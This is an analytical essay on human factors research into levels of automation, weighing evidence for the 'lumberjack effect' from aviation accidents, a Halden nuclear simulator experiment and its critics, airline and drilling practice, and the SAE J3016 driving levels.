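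Even a claim about probability can be tested only if it specifies roughly how much the risk rises and under what conditions. Endsley lists factors other than the level that affect the risk: competing tasks, time on task, training, how designers implemented the automation, and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lumberjack model includes no such conditions. It predicts that more automation will have these effects in general, so its supporters should either demonstrate them in realistic settings or revise the model. Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument on this point. Endsley's list is plausible, but a designer who has to consider all of these factors is no longer predicting performance from the degree of automation.

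Her explanation of the mixed results on situation awareness shows how much the other conditions can matter. A highly automated system frees some of people's attention, and at first they may use it to follow the situation more closely. Once they have other work to do, they tend to attend to that instead. Similarly, a review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers who took up other tasks had poorer situation awareness with either kind of automation than when driving manually. The review explains that the two kinds differ because a driver using cruise control still has to watch the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can look away, "for better or worse". The level of automation therefore doesn't determine what drivers will do with the attention it frees.

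Recent reviews address related questions but don't settle this one. Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, started from mixed findings. In some studies partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while in others workload was about the same as in manual driving. Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on industrial systems that put workers' well-being first, still cites the 2014 paper as the evidence for the trade-off.

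The most relevant of the new reviews is *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies. Of the seven influences on situation awareness that it identified, the type of task had the strongest association. Situation awareness had a moderate positive association with performance. This supports one link in the lumberjack explanation, since people who understand a situation better tend to perform better. But the association is only moderate, so people can lose awareness and still cope, or understand a failure and still respond badly. Researchers also measure situation awareness in many different ways, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews the existing systematic reviews of those measures.

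### What accident records can show

Because experiments with professionals are scarce, Endsley also draws on accidents. She classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013 that Gawron had listed. In 58% of them, by her count, the crew were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. In 27% they were confused about what the automation was doing, and in 36% they had trouble directing it. Some cases belong in more than one group.

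Accident records are good evidence that professionals doing their normal jobs also lose track of automated systems, as students do in simplified laboratory tasks. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami became absorbed in an apparent landing gear fault. A light push on the control wheel disengaged the autopilot function that was holding their altitude, the crew didn't hear the warning, and the aircraft crashed.

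Other cases on the list have less to do with how much the crew had automated. In 1992 the crew of an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg apparently selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a flight path angle of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed. Another A320 pilot had made almost the same mistake at San Diego in 1990, setting 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. That crew recovered, but only after the aircraft had descended well below its minimum altitude. Both crews were actively instructing the automation, using controls that made two very different commands easy to confuse. A clearer panel could have helped them without changing the level of automation.

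Endsley includes such cases because she takes the lumberjack effect to cover confusion and awkward controls as well as the out-of-the-loop problem. This broad definition adds examples but weakens the connection with levels, since a badly designed mode switch can cause trouble in a modestly automated aircraft too. At least one entry is hard to connect with any degree of automation. In the summary of a 2005 runway overrun in Chicago, Gawron blames the pilot for using reverse thrust too late and doesn't mention an automated system.

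A more basic limit is that any such list leaves out the flights without problems. Gawron collected examples of human factors problems on the flight deck, so the list can't show how often crews with the same automation flew without trouble. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that highly automated flights had 15 accidents in 9.5 million hours and less automated flights had five in half a million. The highly automated flights would have had three times as many accidents, but their accident rate would be about 1.6 per million hours, compared with 10 for the others.

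Even those rates wouldn't test the lumberjack effect, because they mix routine flying with failures. Testing it would require counting how often the automation failed at each degree of automation and how often the crew recovered. Recoveries are the hardest to count, since a crew that notices and fixes a problem in ten seconds may leave no record.

Figures for the share of accidents that involve automation have the same weakness. Claims Journal (2018) reported that airline disasters had become rarer while automation-related crashes made up a growing share of them. If an industry goes from 100 accidents, ten involving automation, to 20 accidents, eight involving automation, the share rises from 10% to 40% even though there are fewer accidents of both kinds. The article also cites a 2013 FAA report on 26 accidents, a different set from Endsley's. In more than 60% of them, pilots made errors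 after an abrupt change in their automated systems. The FAA's team had picked accidents that involved problems in managing the flight path, where one would expect to find trouble with automation.

An older study suggests the opposite but is no more decisive. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) found that automation problems made no statistically significant contribution to the total number of accidents in US records from 1983 to 1999, while mechanical problems did. The study had only about sixteen years of data, and it compared causes of accidents rather than aircraft with more and less automation.

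Voluntary reports may not capture all the recoveries that accident records miss. NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes and near misses. Gawron notes that when an FAA team reviewed incident reports in 1996, it found a lack of mode awareness in 6% of them, fewer than it might have expected. The team suggested that pilots have difficulty reporting something they weren't aware of.

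## The nuclear control room test and the replies to it

A full-scope simulator avoids several weaknesses of student experiments and accident records, because the operators are professionals and the researchers choose what fails and see every recovery. Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) has three full-scope nuclear simulators at its Halden laboratory. During an experiment, researchers in a gallery control the scenario and judge how well the crew copes.

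Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect in 2020 using an experiment from this laboratory. They found no sign that crews handled a failure worse with more automation, and operators' situation awareness appeared to improve. Wickens, Endsley and others have since disputed most of the experiment's design.

### What the crews did

Eight crews of three licensed operators worked through four scenarios. A computerised system helped them carry out plant procedures, and its share of the work ranged from a manual condition through three increasing degrees of support. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the slides from a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, dates the experiment to 2002, long before the data appeared in print. The degrees of automation were assigned later, using a profile based on the four stages and an industry standard published in 2011.

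Each scenario had three phases:

1. The crew ran a periodic test of the pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes. They opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve closed as it should. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew were supposed to shut it off with a block valve.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant brought the relief system into use. Ideally the crew closed the block valve quickly, before the temperature fell sharply and the reactor lost coolant.
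3. The reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again and exposed the same fault.

A different valve failed in each scenario. The disturbance was an electrical failure in one, a failed cooling pump in another, and a leak in the other two. The procedure system kept working, but it couldn't go on to the next step while the valve was stuck.

| Measure | Result as automation increased |
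|---|---|
| Response time | No detected effect |
| Task performance, on the laboratory's own scoring system | No detected effect |
| Workload | No detected effect |
| Situation awareness, from a questionnaire after each scenario | Better |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties | Worse |

The authors put most weight on situation awareness, because the lumberjack effect predicts that it will fall. They report a linear upward trend that accounts for 30% of the variation in scores (p = 0.01). A linear test suits a prediction of steady decline, but it makes the awareness result look stronger relative to the operators' ratings. A test of whether the four conditions differed at all explains about 11% of the variation in awareness, calculated from the figures in the slides, with a p-value right at the 0.05 threshold.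 The same test gives 41% for cooperation and 20% for out-of-the-loop difficulties, so the operators' complaints were the clearest pattern in the data.

### The studies behind the scepticism

In their 2018 talk, Jamieson and Skraaning traced their doubts about levels to this experiment and three other simulator studies connected with Halden, all of which they had reanalysed.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers expected many out-of-the-loop problems. They screened the records for lost awareness and poor performance, and also used interviews, video and a process expert who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to lose track. They identified 17 probable cases and 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected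 loss of performance was absent. But the automation did most of the work throughout, so the study can't show whether the crews would have done better with less automation.

A 1998 study raised doubts about the levels themselves. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the controllers, protections and automatic programs had done. They counted activations, added up durations and subtracted the operators' manual work. Different formulas could produce almost any classification, and none matched the experts' sorting. This is good evidence that a busy plant has no obvious single level of automation, as critics of the scales had long argued.

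The remaining study, run on a French simulator in 2002, also varied how much of a procedure the computer carried out. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no detected effect on how well participants handled failures, or on their awareness or workload. The reported statistics imply that there were only six participants. Most were engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system, although a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. Poorer handling of failures would be hard to detect in such a small study.

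### Situation awareness and the operators' opinions

Wickens and colleagues published five objections alongside the experiment in 2020. *The Harder They Fall* (2020), the experimenters' reply, appeared in the same issue of *Human Factors*. Endsley reopened the argument in 2024.

One objection concerns the awareness questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight process parameters, such as pressure or temperature, on a six-point scale. The researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts about what mattered. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant.

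General knowledge doesn't easily explain the upward trend, because the same operators worked in all four conditions. A more serious problem is that knowing what matters is different from knowing its current state. An operator who has to act on a stuck valve needs the second kind of knowledge, which the questionnaire didn't measure.

Endsley also objected to the timing, because by the end of a scenario a crew may have worked out what had gone wrong, and a good score might reflect hindsight. She added that nobody had validated the questionnaire and that the only references for it were two unpublished internal documents.

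In their 2024 reply, Jamieson and Skraaning said that, despite years of effort, no awareness measure has been validated well enough for process control. They had avoided freezing the simulation because interruptions can disturb the work. The valve fault also recurred throughout each scenario, so operators had to keep it in mind rather than recall an isolated event. The questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking method that checked whether operators looked at the displays that experts thought important. In two studies, the correlation between that method and a freeze-based measure had an absolute value of about 0.5.

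These are sensible reasons for trying the questionnaire, but the correlation was found with the eye-tracking method, and a questionnaire about importance could behave quite differently. Jamieson and Skraaning also noted that the questionnaire had responded to changes of scenario in another experiment. That shows it is sensitive to something, but not that it detects lost awareness when automation fails.

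They were right to reject another of Endsley's criticisms. She doubted the trend because the 95% confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped heavily. Suppose operators' scores range from 40 to 90 and every operator gains five points with more automation. The intervals around the averages will overlap because operators differ so much, even though all of them improved. When the same people work in every condition, the test has to be based on each person's change.

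Wickens and colleagues complained that the experimenters asked operators about exactly the problems the lumberjack effect predicts, got the predicted answers and then discounted them. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation, agreed in 2024 that the operators' ratings deserved weight. In his view, experts can sense that a sudden extra demand would exceed their capacity, even when they are coping well.

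Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack effect predicts performance, not how people feel about it, and that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar equipment, a dislike of automation or bias from the experimenters. Any of these is possible, but unfamiliarity could equally have affected the awareness scores, which Jamieson and Skraaning accept. The ratings are a reason to doubt that highly automated procedures were harmless, especially if the performance measures could have missed a real effect, though they aren't evidence that the crews handled the valve worse.

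### What eight crews can detect

Each crew worked in every condition, so comparing two degrees of automation gives eight differences, one for each crew. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual threshold, the true average difference would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of those differences, which measures how much the crews vary around their average change.

Suppose, for example, that the standard deviation is 20 seconds. The experiment could then reliably detect only delays of about 23 seconds or more. If automation delayed the average crew by 10 seconds, an experiment with eight crews would find a significant result less than one time in four. A trend test across all four conditions would change these figures somewhat, but it would still use data from only eight crews.

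The lack of a significant effect therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but is little evidence against a moderate one. Performance may have been harmed, unaffected or improved. The tests of awareness scores and ratings were more likely to detect a difference, because they appear to treat the 24 operators individually. This may partly explain why the study found better awareness but no significant change in performance.

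Wickens and colleagues asked Jamieson and Skraaning to report the experiment's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. They replied that calculating power afterwards from the observed result is questionable. They're right, since a figure calculated that way mostly restates the p-value. But one can calculate, without using the result, how large an effect an experiment with eight crews could detect, and that calculation supports Wickens and colleagues' objection.

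They accepted that the original power may have been weak for response time and task performance, and their better answer was to reanalyse the results with two more test scenarios from the same series. They again found no significant effect (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance), and gave the power as 0.94. The reanalysis strengthens the case against a large effect, and Endsley's 2024 critique doesn't address it. However, a power of 0.94 refers to an effect of a particular size, and the test could still have missed a smaller one. If the extra data came from the same crews, each crew's average would be more precise, but the number of crews would be no larger.

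Loft suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure how much better the data fit "no effect" than a stated alternative. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the result would depend on subjective starting assumptions. It would, but both sides could state their assumptions in advance. A Bayesian analysis of eight crews might also show that the data favour neither side, which would be more informative than further argument about what a missing effect means.

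### Order, surprise and competing work

Endsley added that the order of the conditions could have hidden an effect. Crews might improve with practice or tire during the session, and she thought eight crews were too few to balance the order of four conditions properly. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order for each crew, as the design requires, but conceded that a more systematic scheme would have been good practice.

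Eight crews would have been enough for a counterbalanced design. Four orders can put each condition once in every position and once directly after each of the others, so two crews could have followed each order. Random orders don't favour any condition on average, but with eight crews they can easily come out uneven. They also leave practice effects in the data as noise, which makes a real difference between conditions harder to find.

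Her objection about surprise is harder to answer. Every scenario had a stuck relief valve, so after the first one the crews probably expected another. The opening phase also gave them a chance to see the fault before it became dangerous. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the block valve solution was far from obvious. Some crews never found it, others found it late, and crews that had used it once didn't always apply it promptly in the next scenario.

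This shows that the task was hard enough to reveal differences between crews, but not that the fault surprised them, which matters because the out-of-the-loop problem is largely about people who don't expect to be needed. Loft made the same criticism of automation research generally, including the nuclear experiment. People often miss the first failure but detect later ones better, yet most experiments present several failures in a session. The student experiments that support the lumberjack effect often share this weakness, so the effect's defenders can't direct this criticism at the nuclear study alone.

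Endsley also argued that the operators had no competing task, which would have protected them from losing track of what was happening. The authors called this "grossly incorrect" because their crews had to watch the whole plant, diagnose several developing problems and keep up with procedures, all at once. Their reply is more convincing, since a disturbance in a control room creates plenty of competing work. But the experiment didn't vary the amount of competing work, so it can't show whether automation would do more harm to a busier crew.

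Endsley offered two further explanations for the missing effect. Automation may do less harm to people working through a checklist than to people controlling something continuously, and the procedure displays may have shown clearly what the system was doing. The authors replied, as they had to her other conditions, that the lumberjack effect has no such exceptions.

### No routine condition

The nuclear experiment tested only one side of the lumberjack trade-off. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, the 2020 paper says the study did not measure routine performance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the automation helped when everything worked.

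Despite this limitation, the experiment can still test the prediction that more automation makes failures harder to handle, because that prediction can be wrong whether or not routine work improves. But a designer would still want to know the effect on both, because automation that doesn't help in normal operation isn't worth buying, even if it does no harm in a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning's own classification of the experiment also changed. When they first reported the result in 2018, they entered it under routine performance and left the column for performance after a breakdown empty. Two years later they presented it as performance under failure. Both labels are defensible, since the crews were dealing with a plant fault while their procedure system worked as designed. The experiment's meaning therefore depends heavily on what counts as a failure of automation.

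### What counts as an automation failure

Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve had failed in the experiment, not the automation. The lumberjack effect concerns people who rely on automation that then fails, so a proper test would have made the procedure system crash, recommend a wrong step or miss a critical change in the relief system. They thought a highly automated system that keeps working and helps with a fault might well improve the crew's response.

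Skraaning and Jamieson replied in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to explain how people perform. They use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) writes that the automation in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. A definition that counts only faults inside the automation would not classify either accident as an automation failure.

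Wickens and Angelina Sebok, who co-wrote the 2020 critique, had used a much broader definition in 2017 that counted any unexpected behaviour by the automation. A procedure system that halts because a valve is stuck would arguably meet that definition.

The article's taxonomy has three categories of problems that automation causes and a fourth for mistakes by people and organisations.

| Category | Examples |
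|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A programming error produces wrong output; the automation loses power |
| Systemic automation failure | A faulty sensor triggers erratic behaviour; two automatic systems work against each other; automation hides a failed component |
| Breakdown in human-automation interaction | The system enters a hidden mode; it gives misleading support; it blocks an action the operator needs to take |
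| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | An operator sets up the automation wrongly because it is hard to use; training is inadequate |

The stuck valve fits best under systemic failures, since a fault in the plant left a working system unable to continue. Endsley, who sided with Wickens on his other four objections, agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that such a failure was relevant. But the objection still has some force, because a procedure system that stops at a stuck valve may draw the crew's attention to it, whereas the 737 MAX software kept acting on bad data. Automation that stops is probably much easier for operators to handle than automation that keeps going, and an experiment with the first kind can't show how people would cope with the second.

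The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published fifteen commentaries on the article. Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each kind of failure. Loft found that the categories overlap. Misleading support, for instance, could come from a programming error or from poor design. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had grouped failures by how they arise rather than by how operators experience them. This rule is workable for classification, but designers mostly want to know what operators will experience.

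Van Paassen and co-authors (2024) proposed a rival scheme that sorts failures into basic, design-induced, coordination and systemic ones. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is performing as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson thought this too narrow, because researchers would first have to learn which failures recur.

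Kanaan and Donmez wrote the most useful commentary for the dispute, applying the taxonomy to research on automated driving. They reviewed 164 studies and could classify 93 of them. Of these, 82 involved interaction breakdowns, mainly cars that entered unexpected or hidden modes, and only two used systemic failures. The count supports Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint that experiments cover too few kinds of failure, but it contradicts their suggestion that researchers almost always used a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation.

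Skraaning and Jamieson noted in their reply that none of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual choice of failures as realistic. They accepted Endsley's point that evidence on the effects of each kind of failure was still missing and said they were collecting it. Skraaning describes the new experiments, in which individual operators run a simulated small modular reactor. In the scenarios, automation hides a process failure, keeps working toward its goals without detecting one, or works against another automatic system. The results should show whether systemic failures cause problems for operators. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would also have to vary the degree of automation.

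### A test both sides would have to accept

Most of the objections translate directly into requirements for a better experiment.

| Disputed point | What the new test would need |
|---|---|
| What failed | Some runs in which the procedure system gives a wrong step, and others in which it works but a valve or sensor fails |
| Routine performance | Runs in which nothing fails, scored the same way |
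| Situation awareness | Questions about the current state of the plant during some runs, with the importance questionnaire afterwards |
| Operators' ratings | A written prediction from each side, before the test, of what the ratings will show |
| Order of conditions | A balanced set of orders |
| Competing work | Lighter and heavier versions of the same scenario |

The two sides would also have to agree on the smallest loss of performance that matters. If they chose half a standard deviation, a one-sided test would need about 27 crews, each working at both a low and a high degree of automation. With that many crews, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting such a loss if it exists, and the same chance of ruling it out if automation makes no difference.

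Testing how crews handle a surprise failure would require far more crews, because each crew can meet its first failure only once. Half the crews would have to meet it with little automation and half with a lot, and detecting the same difference of half a standard deviation would take about 50 crews in each group. A nuclear laboratory is unlikely to recruit a hundred licensed crews for one experiment.

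Students could supply some of the numbers if researchers checked how well they stand in for professionals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried this with common control room tasks. Its researchers ran three large experiments with novices, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to validate the findings. Researchers could similarly measure how several hundred students respond to a first failure, then repeat part of the test with as many professional crews as they could find.

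*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* tested students on two automated procedures, one that acted with the operator's consent and one that acted unless the operator intervened. The students felt more time pressure at the higher level of automation, with an average rating of 28 against 19, but reacted faster to a second task. Their overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly. Adding failures of both kinds to a set-up like this would be an inexpensive first step.

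Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what each outcome would mean. If crews handled both kinds of failure clearly worse with more automation, Jamieson and Skraaning would have to accept that the lumberjack effect extends to complex work. If the test ruled out the agreed loss for both kinds, Wickens and Endsley would have to stop offering the effect as general guidance for such settings. If crews did worse only when the procedure system itself went wrong, Wickens's objection to the valve would have been right, but designers would need a separate account of accidents in which the automation works as intended.

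## How the scales have fared in aviation, drilling and driving

Levels of automation could be useful to practitioners even if they predict little about how a nuclear crew will handle a stuck valve. An airline might use them to write procedures, or a regulator to decide which cars need approval. Kaber disagrees with Jamieson and Skraaning about whether practitioners do find them useful. He cites the car industry, while they cite airlines and drilling engineers.

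### Airlines that dropped their levels

An airliner's automatic flight system includes an autopilot that flies the aircraft, a flight director that shows pilots how to steer, an autothrottle that sets engine power, and a flight management system that calculates the route. Airlines write policies on how pilots should use these parts. A US working group reviewed the policies in 2013 in the FAA's *OUFPMS Report* (Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems). Some airlines let pilots use whatever they considered appropriate, while others required the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances.

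Several airlines started with rigid definitions of automation levels, arranged in a simple hierarchy. After using them in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy exists, because pilots select automation features independently and in different combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation.

If a crew could switch each of the four parts on or off separately, there would be 16 combinations, but a scale that added one part at a time would include only five. There is also no obvious way to rank an aircraft with the autopilot on and the autothrottle off against one with the opposite settings. Kaber had a similar difficulty when he matched his own levels to the modes of the MD-11.

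Ranking automation in levels also makes it tempting to tell confused pilots to drop straight to the lowest one. Some policies recommended that crews switch off all the automatic flight systems until they had sorted out the problem. The working group thought this might be too simple, since in some aircraft it could be better to disengage the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

The working group based its finding on interviews and other references. Interviews can show that the definitions fitted cockpits badly, but not that flying became safer without them. The finding also concerns how pilots operate aircraft, and the working group distinguished an airline's operating policy from a manufacturer's design policy. A defender of the levels could therefore argue that the airlines misused a design aid, although the airlines' reason for giving up the levels, that features combine freely,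 applies to designers too.

Kathy Abbott, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on flight-deck human factors, was more balanced in *Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems* (2014). She called levels a useful concept for communicating ideas but said they "can be hard to put into practice". She added that the airlines had kept definitions for the two extremes, everything on and everything off. They had no further use for the intermediate levels, which distinguish a scale from a choice between manual and automatic.

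Abbott recommended that airlines replace their automation policies with policies on managing the flight path, in which automated systems are one tool among others. A later FAA committee made the same point in *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-10*. A policy about levels of automation can distract pilots from their job of keeping the aircraft where it should be by focusing them on managing the automation itself.

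### One question at a drilling workshop

At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop on automated drilling in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, presented the 1978 scale and the 1999 taxonomy. He said the society's technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea over its previous five or six meetings. He then asked whether anyone there found it useful, and nobody said yes.

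Jamieson, who was in the audience, was by his own account "nonplussed". He stood up to check that he had understood. Chapman replied that the section considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

The audience's silence is weak evidence, because Jamieson and Skraaning don't say how many people attended or how many had tried to use levels on a project. Some may have had no opinion, and others may not have wanted to contradict the speaker. The story also came into the debate through a critic of levels. The five or six meetings are better evidence, because they suggest that engineers with a real design problem considered the scales at some length and rejected them. But the account leaves out what the engineers tried to do with the scales and what they used instead.

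Jamieson and Skraaning draw a fairly mild conclusion from the two cases. They write that practitioners who apply a taxonomy can find that it "does not survive beyond the conceptual design phase". Kaber could accept much of this, since a year later he recommended the original levels only for that phase.

### The six driving levels

Kaber's best example is the driving levels that SAE first issued in January 2014 in a document known as J3016. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), was published in September. Its levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task" (steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events) and who takes over when the system can't continue.

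| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving, supervise constantly and intervene when needed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, supervise constantly and intervene when needed |
| 3 | Does all the driving under defined conditions | Take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
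| 4 | Does all the driving under defined conditions and deals with its own failures | Nothing while the system is engaged |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | Nothing while the system is engaged |

As on the 1978 scale, the steps between levels are different kinds of change. At level 2, the system handles one more control than at level 1. At level 3, the car takes over watching the road from the person, and at level 4 it also takes over dealing with failures. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in where the system can drive.

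SAE assigns levels to features rather than whole vehicles, which avoids a mistake that critics of levels often describe. The same car can be at level 2 while its motorway assistant is on and at level 0 when the driver switches it off. This partly answers the Defense Science Board's earlier complaint that a system can be at several levels at once.

### Why industry and regulators adopted J3016

By 2014, SAE, the US road safety regulator NHTSA and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had competing sets of levels for driving automation. An industry research consortium compared them in its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* and found that SAE's best matched the five factors it considered important. The US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's levels in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016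 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers were to use SAE's definitions to determine the levels of their own systems, and NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed.

A common vocabulary helps an industry that sells the same cars under many legal systems. The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2021), lists four purposes: clarifying the driver's role, settling which systems a law or standard covers, providing a framework for specifications, and making communication clearer and quicker. SAE prepared it with the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes an equivalent document. One of the people behind J3016 told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that critics "couldn't even be having these arguments without this framework". Some of the autonomy levels now proposed for AI agents are modelled on J3016.

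Regulators still use the numbered levels in their rules. In August 2026 China's industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for automated driving (China Daily, *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*, 2026), the country's first for systems at levels 3 and 4 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was approved in June (China Daily, *Automated driving global code greenlit*, 2026). SAE also uses "automated driving system" for any system from level 3 to level 5, although a regulator can use the term without ranking the systems it covers.

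J3016 has also changed as people used it. Eley, King and colleagues (2024) describe in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* how J3016 began as common terminology for technical work and later came to cover human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance. This is some evidence against the view that a scale inevitably keeps its users' attention on the machine. SAE published the report for J3016's tenth anniversary, so it is hardly a neutral source.

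### What the levels leave out

SAE excludes automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and some kinds of lane-keeping assistance from its taxonomy because they intervene only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. It also excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver.

These exclusions make sense for deciding who is driving, because a person whose car might brake by itself once a year still has to drive it. But they make the level a poor guide to how much the car can do. Two cars can both be at level 0 even if only one can stop itself before a collision. On the 1978 scale, emergency braking would rank high, at about level 7, because the computer decides and acts without asking. Warnings belong to the first two of the four stages, acquiring and analysing information. J3016 leaves these stages out unless the car is also doing some of the driving.

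Jamieson and Skraaning noticed that SAE's definition of the driving task includes control of speed and steering, yet SAE leaves out several systems that take control of both. They accepted that this might be a useful simplification but wondered how well it could support design specifications and regulation. Even SAE has found it hard to explain the boundary to the public. SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), lists automatic emergency braking as an example of a level 0 feature.

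### The trouble with levels 2 and 3

At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and in the 2018 edition the driver "performs the remainder" of the driving task. Canellas and Haga call this a textbook case of leftover allocation, the default that Kaber and Endsley had warned about. The driver has to watch for anything the car misses, judge when the system is appropriate to use, and take over immediately when it isn't. Canellas and Haga compare this to joining a two-person team in which only your partner has seen the instructions, you may have to finish the job without notice, and any failure is your fault.

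Canellas and Haga's main example is Walter Huang, who died in California in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier. Tesla said Huang knew its Autopilot was not perfect, and that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga argue that the inattention was foreseeable, because decades of research had shown that people are bad at monitoring automation for long periods. A designer who ignores such a known danger could be legally liable.

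This is a strong argument against the design of such cars, but a weaker one against the scale. Canellas and Haga describe the cars and the deaths as symptoms of a failed system of levels, yet Tesla might well have built the same product without SAE's levels. They come closer to showing that the scale did harm when they point out that, in 2020, level 2 was the highest level many US states allowed without formal regulation. A manufacturer could avoid that regulation by keeping the driver formally in charge. SAE assigns levels according to the manufacturer's design intent, so the same steering and braking equipment could be classed as level 2 or higher, depending on what the manufacturer expects of the driver. Canellas and Haga don't show that any company chose level 2 for this reason.

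Kaber objects to SAE's level 3, at which the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. According to EE World's summary of his 2018 article, he thought this level should involve the driver more, particularly in navigating, monitoring the surroundings, and monitoring the system and intervening.

There is a good human factors reason for this change. According to *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, by researchers at MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports, drivers watch the road less well when they are not also controlling the car from moment to moment, so they can't hand over control and stay as ready to respond. The paper recommends that drivers at levels 2 and 3 help steer, or that the car give them continuous feedback about what it is doing.

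But a driver who has to monitor the surroundings is doing what SAE requires at level 2. Kaber's version would therefore blur the boundary that matters most to lawyers, the one between cars whose drivers must watch the road and cars whose drivers needn't. It would also take away much of the reason to buy a level 3 car. Kaber had to change one of J3016's most important definitions to make the standard describe drivers realistically, which suggests that the version that works well in law may not be the one a designer needs.

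### How drivers read the levels

Engineers and regulators evidently use NHTSA's driving categories to communicate well enough to write policies and standards, although Sheridan thought the categories unsuitable even for communication. Drivers seem to find them much harder to understand.

The AgeLab researchers tested this in an online survey in July 2018. They showed 111 people SAE's names and definitions for the six levels, and another 181 people plainer alternatives. For each level, participants ticked the tasks they would have to perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They scored a point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank.

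The average score was 2.77 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for someone who tossed a coin for each box. People did best at the extremes, where either the person or the car does everything.

Plainer wording didn't reliably help. The researchers compared the best-scoring of their alternative terms with SAE's.

| SAE's term | Alternative | Which scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| No Driving Automation | Intervention Technology | SAE's |
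| Driver Assistance | Assisted Driving | The alternative |
| Partial Driving Automation | Supervised Driving | No significant difference |
| Conditional Driving Automation | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | The alternative |
| High Driving Automation | Conditional Self-Driving | SAE's |
| Full Driving Automation | Driverless | No significant difference |

Both the names and the definitions differed, so the results can't show which words caused the confusion. "Self-Driving Test Vehicle", for instance, described a car with a professional supervisor, which is not what SAE means by level 3.

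The average scores also don't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. "Conditional Self-Driving" scored only 1.62, but the correct answer was that the person would do none of the tasks, so participants could only err by expecting to do too much, which is harmless. The definition limited the system to certain conditions, such as motorways, and participants may reasonably have been thinking about the rest of the journey. At level 2 a wrong answer could be dangerous, because a driver might think that the car was watching the road.

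The participants were about 62 on average, and they were reading definitions, not driving. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance, many of whom were willing to look away from the road or do other things while using it. The survey's researchers thought these owners might not understand that the driver must stay attentive. The survey suggests that people who own the technology are confused too, but it concerns particular products and doesn't show that SAE's labels cause the confusion.

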